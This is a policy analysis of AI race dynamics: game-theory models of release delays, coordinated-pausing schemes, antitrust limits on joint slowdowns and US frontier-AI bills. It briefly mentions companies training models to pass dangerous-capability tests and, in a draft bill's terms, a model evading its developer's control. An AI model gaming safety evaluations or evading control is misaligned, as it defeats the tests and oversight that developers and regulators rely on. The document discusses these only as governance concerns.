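With the danger constant at 0.9, continued pacing is worth 0.400 to each firm in the model. Breaking away is worth 0.345 if the rival notices at once, 0.382 if it notices after 0.3 units of time and 0.410 if it notices after 1 unit. Breaking away becomes the better choice once the rival's lag in noticing exceeds about 0.6 units. The time units are abstract and don't translate into days. If the danger is high enough, pacing remains the better choice however long the lag.

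A legal delay would lengthen this lag if rivals first learn of a model at its release, but shorten it if the law made developers announce a model when its wait began. Two laws with the same 45-day delay could therefore have opposite effects on whether developers trust each other to go slowly. Fudenberg and Koh propose that firms reveal internal progress before deployment, for example through resident evaluators from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models.

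The lag's one direct benefit is that safety keeps improving while a model waits. If both firms are racing, safety is therefore somewhat further along when each model reaches the public. But this is a one-time gain, and the gap between capability and safety keeps widening at the same rate as before.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a less favorable conclusion about release delays because their model places the danger in developing the technology, not in using it. Each of two firms advances until it decides to stop for good. A disaster can strike while either is still advancing, but once both have stopped, they can safely use what they have built. A delay before release therefore prevents no disasters in this model. A common cap on development would help the firms, because past a certain point each month of joint racing harms them more than it benefits them.

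In this model too, if a firm takes too long to learn that its rival has stopped, neither dares to stop first, and both may race until disaster strikes. In the paper's numerical example, that outcome becomes possible when firms take more than 15 units of time, on average, to learn that a rival has stopped.

Faster news isn't always better, though. Fudenberg and Koh also consider two firms that each suspect the other might not stop under any circumstances. They may still manage to stop together on an agreed date. But if news travels quickly, each is tempted to continue a little longer to check that the other has really stopped, which can ruin the agreement. Only when news is faster still can one of them safely stop first.

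This seems to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that the race is safest when teams lack information. The results differ because their teams choose precautions once and can't react to each other, so with more information a leader learns only how close the next team is. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to a rival's actions. That is more realistic, since AI developers release systems repeatedly, but a public filing would show developers both that a rival is following the rules and how far behind it is.

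### When waiting itself makes a model safer

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) is more favorable to a release delay because its players choose when to deploy rather than how fast to research. Each player has an AI that becomes safer the longer they hold it. The first to deploy takes the whole prize if their AI is safe, but both players suffer the same catastrophe if it isn't.

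Suppose the prize is worth 100, deploying costs 10, a catastrophe costs 200 and the AI has a 50% chance of being safe. Deploying first is worth 50 − 100 − 10 = −60, and letting the rival deploy is worth −100, so each player would rather deploy even though it expects to lose by doing so. If a catastrophe costs 1,000 instead, the two values are −460 and −500, and deploying is still better by 40. The size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the choice, because a player who waits faces the same expected loss from it when the rival deploys.

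Tan describes this as a reason why fear of disaster won't stop a race. It is the most extreme case of the committee's problem, in which a rival's release would cause all of the harm even if the committee vetoed its own company's release. The result depends on that assumption. If the rival might also wait, or might deploy something safer, the risk of catastrophe no longer cancels out when a company compares releasing with waiting.

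In this model, a uniform delay benefits both players, and neither could get this result alone. If a law makes both hold their AI for twice as long, the chance that it is safe rises from 50% to 75% under Tan's learning formula. Deploying first is then worth 75 − 50 − 10 = 15, and coming second is worth −50 instead of −100.

Tan considers two remedies: heavy liability for whoever deploys an unsafe AI, and a rule that the winner share the prize. In the original example, nobody would hurry to deploy if the runner-up received more than 40% of the prize. Tan doesn't analyse a mandatory release delay.

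The delay succeeds here because Tan assumes that time makes an AI safer, whether or not anyone uses it for testing.

### The model that nobody has built

A few papers, including *The Oracle's Gambit*, study release dates directly. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* compares defenders' early access to the time security researchers give a software maker to fix a flaw before they publish it. Economists have worked out the ideal length of that delay. But both papers assume the AI model is already built, and the race papers mostly treat finishing a model and selling it as one event, so neither group can show how a release delay would affect the speed of research.

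A model that could show this would have to give each developer separate dates for finishing and releasing, and let the developer choose how fast to train and how long to test. It would need repeated releases instead of a single prize, with some evidence of how many customers a developer gains from a lead of a few weeks and how many it keeps. It would have to include danger from both internal deployment and release, since the delay affects only the danger from release. It would also have to make safety depend on the work people do during the delay.

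The model would also have to include revenue. The labs in Gan's model get more computing power every month whatever they earn, but real developers pay for chips partly out of sales. A delay that postpones revenue might slow research after all, by shrinking the budget for the next training run, but this wouldn't clearly improve safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when there are few firms, giving each of them more resources can make the outcome safer, because some of the extra goes to precautions. With less money, developers might cut those precautions first.

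Developers can also use an AI system that is awaiting release to help build the next one. In Gan's formal model, the labs' own AI raises research productivity tenfold over the takeoff period, and a lab doesn't have to sell a system to benefit from it.

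## Could developers agree on a delay without a statute?

Developers could agree on a common rule by contract, without legislation. The contract could limit research as well as release, as most of the race models imply it should. It would need a trigger that every company accepts and a way to detect cheating. It would also have to hold up under US antitrust law, which exists largely to stop competitors from agreeing to sell less.

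### One failed test, several pauses

In 2023, two researchers at GovAI designed a scheme in which one company's alarm stops its rivals too. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, divide it into five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to design biological weapons.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it and pauses work on similar models.
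3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. Investigators find out why the model failed, and the developer adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the models reach a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

During a pause, the companies also hold back related research and restrict access to similar models already in use. They can't restrict access to a model once its weights are public, so any company that joins would have to stop publishing the weights of frontier models.

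The scheme gives a safety committee more reason to block a dangerous model. In the earlier example, a committee approved one because a rival would have caused most of the harm anyway. If a failed test also stops the rival, the same committee would block the model, because a hold would prevent nearly all of that harm. The company would also lose less by waiting, since the rival wouldn't be getting ahead in the meantime.

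A coordinated pause also has some advantages over a uniform delay. It starts only when there is a specific danger, lasts as long as the danger does, and stops development as well as release. But the trigger is a shared test rather than a committee's judgement, so if A's committee is worried by something the test doesn't measure, its veto still binds only A.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme.

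| Version | What holds developers to it | Who checks | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | The public and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among developers, with penalties | The other developers | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer's contract with the same auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
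| Required pausing | The law | A regulator | The regulator |

"Coordinated Pausing" favors voluntary pausing least, since one developer that carries on might be enough to cause severe harm. Under a pausing agreement, a developer could decide that a new model was worth more than the fine, pay it and keep going. The paper considers a mutual auditor, shared by several developers, the best compromise between what would help and what companies might accept, and says the law should eventually require pausing.

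If several firms offer to serve as the mutual auditor, developers can pick the most lenient one. Alaga and Schuett allow for several auditors, but any one of them could then stop the whole industry, and the auditors would have to agree on what counts as failing.

### False alarms

If one company's test result can stop another's work, a company can gain from a false alarm. Suppose company A has been selling a model since day 45, and company B plans to release a competing one on day 65. On day 60, A reports that its next model, still in training, has failed a test. If B's model counts as similar and the pause lasts 30 days, B can't release until day 95, and A's lead grows from 20 days to 50. A also loses 30 days of work on its next model, but it may accept that in exchange for the longer lead.

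The trick backfires if A's current product also counts as similar, because A must then restrict access to it. Much therefore depends on the definition of "similar", which Alaga and Schuett leave to later research.

A company that is behind could also gain from a pause by using the time to catch up. To deal with false alarms, Alaga and Schuett mainly propose making the tests transparent and protecting whistleblowers, since faking a result would probably involve several teams. That should deter outright fraud, but it would do less to stop a company from choosing a convenient week to run its hardest tests.

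The opposite temptation, to train models to pass the tests, is probably stronger, because a failed test stops the company that fails it, brings bad publicity and annoys the rest of the industry. Alaga and Schuett suggest keeping some of the tests secret. They say that no empirical evidence yet supports the benefits of their scheme, and no group of developers appears to have tried the full version since.

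### The companies ask for shared limits

In June 2026, Anthropic came close to publicly offering such a deal. According to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), the company wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Such an offer requires little of the company making it until another developer accepts.

On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. The letter didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, but it said that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

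The letter had 1,224 signatures when Mowshowitz reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and 1,324 by early August (Willison, 2026). Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. Mowshowitz quotes an early count in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Geoff Penington of OpenAI signed but warned that a coordinated slowdown would raise antitrust and other issues.

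Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. If it literally is one, the companies would need penalties as well as tools to check on each other.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further in September with a three-step plan. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what the others did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, governments, including authoritarian ones, would coordinate with each other. Evaluator access comes first because nobody can rely on the limits without a way to verify them.

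Amodei conceded that some of the coordination in the second step was "legally challenging" and would need government support. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or for legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial incentives were driving a race to the bottom but questioned whether the industry should police itself. Karpf also noted that Amodei's company was winning the race Amodei proposed to slow.

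### Why a joint delay may be illegal

On 18 September, within a week of the essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business. Their complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* alleges that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and it asks for an injunction and triple damages. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint cites no leaked emails or secret witnesses. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as the offer and OpenAI's response as the acceptance, and it uses Amodei's remark about needing a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk. The consumers don't allege that the safety concerns are fake.

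Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds are illegal *per se*, meaning that once the plaintiff proves the agreement exists, the court doesn't consider justifications for it. Price fixing is the best-known example, and agreements between competitors to limit output are another.

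A joint delay looks much like a limit on output, because the companies would be agreeing not to sell finished products until later. If a court saw it that way, evidence about bioweapons or runaway AI would be irrelevant to whether the companies had broken antitrust law.

Under the rule of reason, the companies could try to justify the delay, but a court might not accept safety as a justification. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended an ethics rule that stopped its members from bidding against each other on price. It argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Court said the Act assumes that competition is good for the public, and that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount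 to repealing the Act.

Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from them. But a company's lawyers have to advise it before any court has ruled. They would have to consider the risk of years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits from state attorneys general, who can sue even if federal officials choose not to.

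Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements, so a company can delay its own model for as long as it likes. But a pause that its rivals can rely on requires measures that would also prove an agreement. A written commitment shows that the companies agreed, a duty to notify each other shows that they communicated, and provisions for inspections and penalties set out the terms in detail. A vague understanding would be harder to prove in court but easier to abandon when a competitor seemed about to release a model.

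Felstead applies this to the versions of coordinated pausing. Voluntary pausing raises little legal concern but probably achieves little. A pausing agreement could be illegal per se. The mutual auditor is easier to defend because developers contract with the auditor rather than each other, although one company's failed test still keeps another company's product off the market.

### What a statute changes

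Felstead argues that if Congress required developers to pause when a model crossed some threshold, the antitrust issue would largely disappear, because companies that obey the law aren't conspiring. The same reasoning applies to a uniform delay required by law. According to Stan, the *Buist* complaint stresses that Congress has enacted no exemption and that no agency compelled the companies to slow down.

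The protection covers only what the law requires. If a statute required a 45-day delay and the developers agreed among themselves to wait 90, the extra 45 days would carry the same risks as an agreement made without a statute. A voluntary promise to the government, such as the White House accord, creates no legal duty either.

Companies can, however, lobby together. Since a 1961 case about railroads that campaigned against truckers, the Supreme Court has held that the Sherman Act doesn't stop competitors from jointly asking for a law, even one that would hurt their rivals. So OpenAI and Anthropic could petition Congress together for a delay they might not be able to agree on privately.

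Felstead calls action by Congress the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Some lawyers doubt that the companies need Congress to act.

### Can safety justify an agreement?

Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the companies have more room to work together on safety than the talk of waivers suggests, because several existing legal routes offer some protection. One established route is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. The letter reduces the risk of a federal case but doesn't bind private plaintiffs like the four in *Buist*.

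In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts about an agreement to slow the rollout of AI. In the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. Several believed courts could already tell honest safety cooperation from a cartel. Another replied that weighing safety against competition is arguably what *Professional Engineers* forbids. One expert opposed an exemption on the grounds that the developers had shown their incentives don't favour safety, and preferred regulation in advance, which is close to the argument for a statute.

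A federal inquiry might produce guidance. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and on 23 February 2026 they opened a joint inquiry into such collaboration. Felstead notes that several respondents asked for protection of safety work among AI developers. The experts in the Chamber's survey were still asking for guidance in mid-November, so the inquiry doesn't seem to have settled the matter.

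Even submissions that favour collaboration may offer little support for a joint delay. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, told the agencies that cooperation among AI firms can be good for competition. But its list of harms to watch for includes restricting output and suppressing innovation, and a plaintiff would argue that a joint delay does both.

AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they could slow down together, but the request has also met political opposition. The Trump administration dismissed it as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC chair Andrew Ferguson had already questioned the companies' sincerity in seeking more regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust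 Shield*). From the other side of politics, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

The optimists are probably right about most safety cooperation. Sharing test methods or accident reports doesn't keep any product off the market, and a court could well find that it improves the products. An agreement on when to release products, which is the kind of cooperation that would relieve race pressure, is much harder to defend.

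### Limits that each company adopts for itself

OpenAI's proposals in November 2026 may be easier to reconcile with antitrust law. Pachocki suggested limits based on *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A lower score means better prediction and, in general, a more capable model. News reports such as *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) presented these as limits for the whole industry. But according to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, each company would adopt the common limits individually and promise not to pass one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

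On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the companies agree on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Each company would have to show that its safeguards work before exceeding the current limit, and the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve (Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures for the measure and offered to work on shared ones. But he pointed out that perplexity takes no account of reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model learns to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay within the limit while its models became far more capable.

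These are limits on capability, so they are closer than a release delay to the policy that follows from the race models. They have no fixed length, and a company that met the safety conditions quickly might not have to wait at all.

If each company decides independently, there is no agreement and Section 1 doesn't apply. But one company has published a proposal and another has replied with data and an offer to collaborate, and the plaintiffs in *Buist* built their case on an exchange much like this. If the companies avoid the risk by promising each other nothing, they are again relying on goodwill.

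### The cigarette advertising ban

When a rule limits one activity, companies may shift their effort to another. This happened with cigarette advertising in the United States. The industry also asked for an antitrust exemption, but got a statute instead.

By the late 1960s, cigarette makers were among the biggest advertisers on American television. Much of that advertising probably moved smokers from one brand to another, so each company had to advertise partly because the others did. In July 1969 the chairman of Philip Morris, Joseph Cullman, told a Senate subcommittee that the manufacturers were willing to leave radio and television together, and asked for antitrust protection to do so. Congress banned the commercials for all manufacturers from 2 January 1971.

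The US ban on broadcast cigarette advertising coordinated the tobacco companies by making them all stop on the same day, without the risk of an antitrust case. According to FTC figures, the industry's spending on advertising and promotion fell from about $360 million in 1970 to about $250 million in 1971.

The saving had disappeared by 1975, when the companies were spending about $490 million, roughly the 1970 level after inflation, on magazines, billboards, promotions and other things the law still allowed. The economist Shi Qi attributes much of the recovery in spending to the companies learning how well the remaining kinds of advertising worked (*The Impact of Advertising Regulation on Industry*, 2013). AI developers under a release delay might similarly shift effort from hurrying tests to speeding up training.

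Shareholders seem to have expected the ban on TV cigarette advertising to help the industry. Mark Mitchell and Harold Mulherin found in *Finessing the Political System* (1988) that tobacco shares earned unusually high returns as the ban made its way through Congress. Woodrow Eckard's *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban* (1991) found signs of weaker competition afterwards. Newer brands had been taking sales from the leading ones, but that trend stopped, and profit margins rose. Television had been the quickest way to introduce a new brand, so losing it hurt newer brands most. The ban may not have caused all of these changes, because other things were changing in the industry at the time and a national ban left no comparable group of unaffected companies.

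The public may have gained less than the companies did. From 1967, stations that ran cigarette commercials also had to give free airtime to anti-smoking messages, and most of those messages disappeared along with the commercials. The economist James Hamilton estimated in 1972 that the messages had reduced smoking by more than the commercials had increased it.

A release delay could favour established AI developers in a similar way, even if the law treated every company equally. Suppose a start-up spends $40 million a month and has just finished its first model. During a 45-day delay, it would spend about $60 million before it could sell anything, while a large competitor could keep selling its current model.

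The effect on newcomers should be smaller than it was for cigarettes, because the start-up gets full access to the market after 45 days, while a new cigarette brand could never advertise on television. The effect would grow if the legislature kept lengthening the delay, or if the paperwork cost a small company as much as a large one.

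## What have legislators proposed, and would it bind everyone equally?

American legislators had written many bills on frontier AI by early December 2026, but none of the main ones would impose a simple waiting period of the same length on every developer. Senator Warner's two access windows, of 21 and 45 days, come closest. The other bills rely on published reports, outside audits or an official's power to stop a particular model.

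Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined the SAFE AI Act on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December in a press release carried by Targeted News Service.

| Text | Length and starting event | Is release forbidden meanwhile? | Who is covered | Penalty | Status |
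|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warner's S.5061 | 21 days of NSA access, counted back from release | Until 21 days after the handover, whether or not testing is finished | Models that perform well at seriously risky tasks | At least $100,000 a day | In committee |
| Warner and Schatz's September bill | 45 days of access for a federal board, counted back from release | Until 45 days after the handover | Developers of the most advanced models | – | Blocked on 29 September |
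| Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days of access before release | No | Companies that choose to take part | None | In force since June |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's S.2938 | Federal evaluation, with no fixed period | No set wait, but fines for skipping the review | Systems above a threshold of computing power | At least $1 million a day | In committee |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | A public report, due by the day of release | Only under an emergency order | Models above a threshold of computing power, with more duties for bigger companies | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Revised in the autumn |
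| MONITOR Act | Approval, with no fixed period | Yes, until approval | Advanced models | – | Introduced on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government testing, with no fixed period | If the model fails federal standards or the Commerce Secretary blocks it | Frontier models | Civil penalties | Discussion draft |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | No waiting period | No | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Up to $1 million per violation in California | Enacted |

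The three state laws are the only proposals here that legislatures have passed. They cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In September their sponsors, Scott Wiener, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, asked the leading companies for an independently verified agreement to pace development, as Wiener's office announced in *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*. Such an agreement raises the antitrust problem. The request also suggests that the sponsors didn't expect their own laws to slow any company down.

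### Windows that may delay nobody

Both of Warner's bills count their days backwards from release, so a developer can give the government access while it finishes and tests the model. The extra wait is

window − own testing time − days between the handover and finishing the model,

or zero if that comes out negative. Developer B, which tests for 10 days, can absorb the 21-day window by handing over a version 11 days before its model is finished, because 21 − 10 − 11 = 0. If the law accepted only finished models, B would wait an extra 11 days. Developer A tests for 45 days, so neither of Warner's windows would delay it at all.

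The 45-day window is harder to meet without delaying release, since B would have to hand over a half-trained version 35 days before finishing. The longer window would therefore delay releases only if somebody compares that version with the one B sells.

The law firm King & Spalding, in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), points out other gaps in S.5061. The bill doesn't make release depend on the NSA finishing its tests, and it has no procedure for developers to dispute the results.

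The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a related framework that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to evaluate each frontier model before release and by a deadline. CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed the deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would bind only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up.

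That deadline sets a maximum wait, while a uniform delay sets a minimum. If CAISI took 10 days over one company's model and 40 over another's, the companies would have the same legal duty but different waits.

An access window can be useful even if it doesn't delay any developer's release. S.5061 would let operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, try a new model against their own systems in a secure test environment before the public gets it. This is a form of head start for defenders, although the bill doesn't guarantee operators any particular share of the 21 days.

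### A fine worth a minute of sales

A delay removes race pressure only if each developer believes that its rivals will obey it. Much of that depends on the penalty.

The writer Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July. If each had half, each would take in about $137 million a day. The minimum fine in S.5061, $100,000 a day, would equal about one minute of that revenue, and the $1 million minimum in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would equal about ten and a half minutes.

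The fines take a larger share of revenue from smaller companies. The July U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue over three years, an average of about $4.6 million a day. For a company at that threshold, a $100,000 fine is 2% of daily revenue and a $1 million fine is 22%.

To deter a company, a fine has to match only the extra profit from shipping early, not the company's whole revenue. Suppose breaking the rule earns one of the two leading companies extra profit equal to 1% of its revenue, or $1.37 million a day. A $100,000 fine takes back 7% of that gain and a $1 million fine takes back 73%, so breaking the rule is still profitable. If the gain were only 0.5% of revenue, the $1 million fine would exceed it.

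These are minimum fines, and a court could impose more. The FRONTIER Act's $1 million is the maximum per violation per day, but the Attorney General could also ask a court for an injunction. An injunction that stops sales would remove the whole benefit of breaking the rule, so it would probably deter violations better than any of the fines.

The seven-day grace period in S.5061 further weakens the bill's fine, because it starts only when the Attorney General notifies the developer. If the notice arrives after five days of unlawful sales, the developer could sell for twelve days and apparently pay no fine. Withdrawing a model that customers have started to rely on would still hurt the developer.

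The fine needed for rivals to trust each other depends on which hold-or-ship game they are playing. In the prisoner's dilemma, shipping always scored 1 point more than holding, so shipping would still be better with an expected fine of 0.5 points. If the expected fine exceeds 1 point, holding is better whatever the rival does, and each company can work out that the same is true for the other.

A smaller fine helps in the stag hunt. Without a fine, company A should hold only if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to hold. An expected fine of 0.5 points lowers that threshold to 25%.

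The expected fine is the amount multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, so a large fine that nobody expects the government to collect does little to deter companies. Making fines a share of revenue would at least keep them in proportion as the companies grow. The European Union's AI Act, for example, allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover for providers of general-purpose models. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, equal to 41 years of S.5061's minimum daily fine.

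### Who falls outside the definitions

Equal treatment also depends on how a bill defines the models it covers. The FRONTIER Act's July text covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning. California's law uses the same number.

In the 4 December essay responding to OpenAI's proposal on perplexity, Jared Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models below that threshold. Some of those models advanced the frontier. A delay based on the threshold would therefore not have applied to most of the year's releases from one of the two leading companies, while a rival with a similar but less efficiently trained model would have had to wait. The July text lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it, so only Congress could fix this.

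The capability test in S.5061 avoids the problem, but it relies on a new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board to develop the evaluations for judging what counts as high performance at a dangerous task. Under the U.S. Senate text, the Board could include experts who work for AI developers. Members would have to disclose their interests and stay out of votes that directly benefit their employers.

Revenue thresholds can also exclude some developers. An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, counts a company as a frontier developer only if its gross revenue exceeds $50 million. The state laws apply a revenue test only to the "large" category, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

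The FRONTIER Act has three tiers. Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model. Those that have spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned more than $50 million over three years must also publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year. Developers with $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue must also undergo continuous assessment by a licensed outside organisation.

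Exempting small companies from audits makes sense because audits cost a start-up proportionally more, but exempting them from a release delay makes less sense. A laboratory that has raised billions of dollars and sold almost nothing could have a model as capable as those of the leading companies. If it could release that model 45 days before they could release theirs, the leading companies would face the same race pressure as before.

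### Stopping one model at a time

In June 2026 the US government held back models from two companies without any of these bills. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), published by the legal publication Lawfare, describes the result as licensing in practice.

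This happened in the same month as Executive Order 14409, which only invites companies to submit models for cybersecurity testing. Companies deciding whether to accept had just seen what the government could do even if they declined, so the arrangement was probably less voluntary than the order's wording suggests.

Anthropic's models were off the market for 19 days, nearly as long as the window in S.5061. But the restriction came after release, and no rival had to wait at the same time. Its effect on race pressure was much like that of a veto by Anthropic's own committee, except that Anthropic couldn't overrule it. The request to OpenAI suggests that officials were willing to restrain more than one developer, but neither company could have known beforehand how long its restriction would last.

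Several bills would put this kind of power into law. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill from July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to shut down or slow models it considers too dangerous (Politico, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026).

The July FRONTIER Act sets out such a power in more detail. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The suspension order would take effect as soon as the developer received it, and would have to state the conditions for lifting it. It would also cover modified versions of the model, so a company couldn't avoid it by slightly fine-tuning the weights.

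The order would bind the named developer, its affiliates and anyone knowingly working with them. A competitor with an equally dangerous model could keep selling it until the Secretary made a separate finding about that model. The share of the harm that a rival would cause anyway, which the committee calls *s*, could therefore stay high.

Unlike a committee, though, the Secretary can issue a second order against another company's model. If the government acted against every comparable model at once, their developers would all face the same rule for as long as the danger lasted. Harmless models would be left alone, which a fixed delay can't do. But equal treatment would then depend on officials choosing it each time and knowing which models every company has.

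### Anthropic's draft bill

Amodei's proposals have become stronger. During the fight over a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which he called "too blunt", he asked Congress to require developers to disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risks before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In a June 2026 policy essay, he called for mandatory tests and for the government to have the power to block releases.

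Anthropic then drafted a bill and circulated it in Congress. Politico obtained the draft in October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarised its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

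Independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, would periodically assess the companies and their models. The companies could pay the evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it already was. Both bills define catastrophic risk as harm to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage, and both give evaluators 72 hours to report, so these numbers don't make the draft weaker.

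Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue the order directly, while under Anthropic's draft the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge, as Neely (2026) noted in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*. The FRONTIER Act also covers more dangers, including chemical and nuclear weapons and crimes such as theft that a model commits without human oversight.

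The June order may be an example of what Hashim meant. The government used export controls to remove two Anthropic models from the market, without having to show a judge that 50 people were in imminent danger. If the draft's limits replaced such powers, Anthropic and every other developer would be harder to stop next time, which makes the draft fairly even-handed but not very protective.

A judge would protect companies from a politically motivated order and might apply the same standard to each of them. But a hearing takes time, and the reported terms don't require a company to delay a model's release until evaluators finish their work.

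Safety advocates reacted angrily, and Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The draft contains no waiting period, which is odd because the company had asked for a common rule and argued that pausing alone would let the least careful developers set the pace. On 30 November, about six weeks after Politico reported on the draft, Amodei proposed a 60- to 90-day wait for everyone.

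### The bills of November and December

The newest bills go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act from Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The MONITOR Act would require every developer to get approval before each release of an advanced model. Approval might take a week for one developer and three months for another, so a company that tested carefully could still lose its lead while it waited. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte, who led the original, is not formally a sponsor.

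The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. It would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal as well as external use, whereas a release delay restricts only external use.

It would also let CAISI require companies to set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources that go into developing them. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. Of the bills' provisions, this one comes closest to the cap on research that the race models support. Companies could set different limits for themselves, so whether it would be a common rule depends on how CAISI used it.

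Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. In Gan's main scenario, the takeoff also lasts 18 months when the labs race. If the takeoff began on the day the bill became law, the bill's limits on pace would take effect as the takeoff ended.

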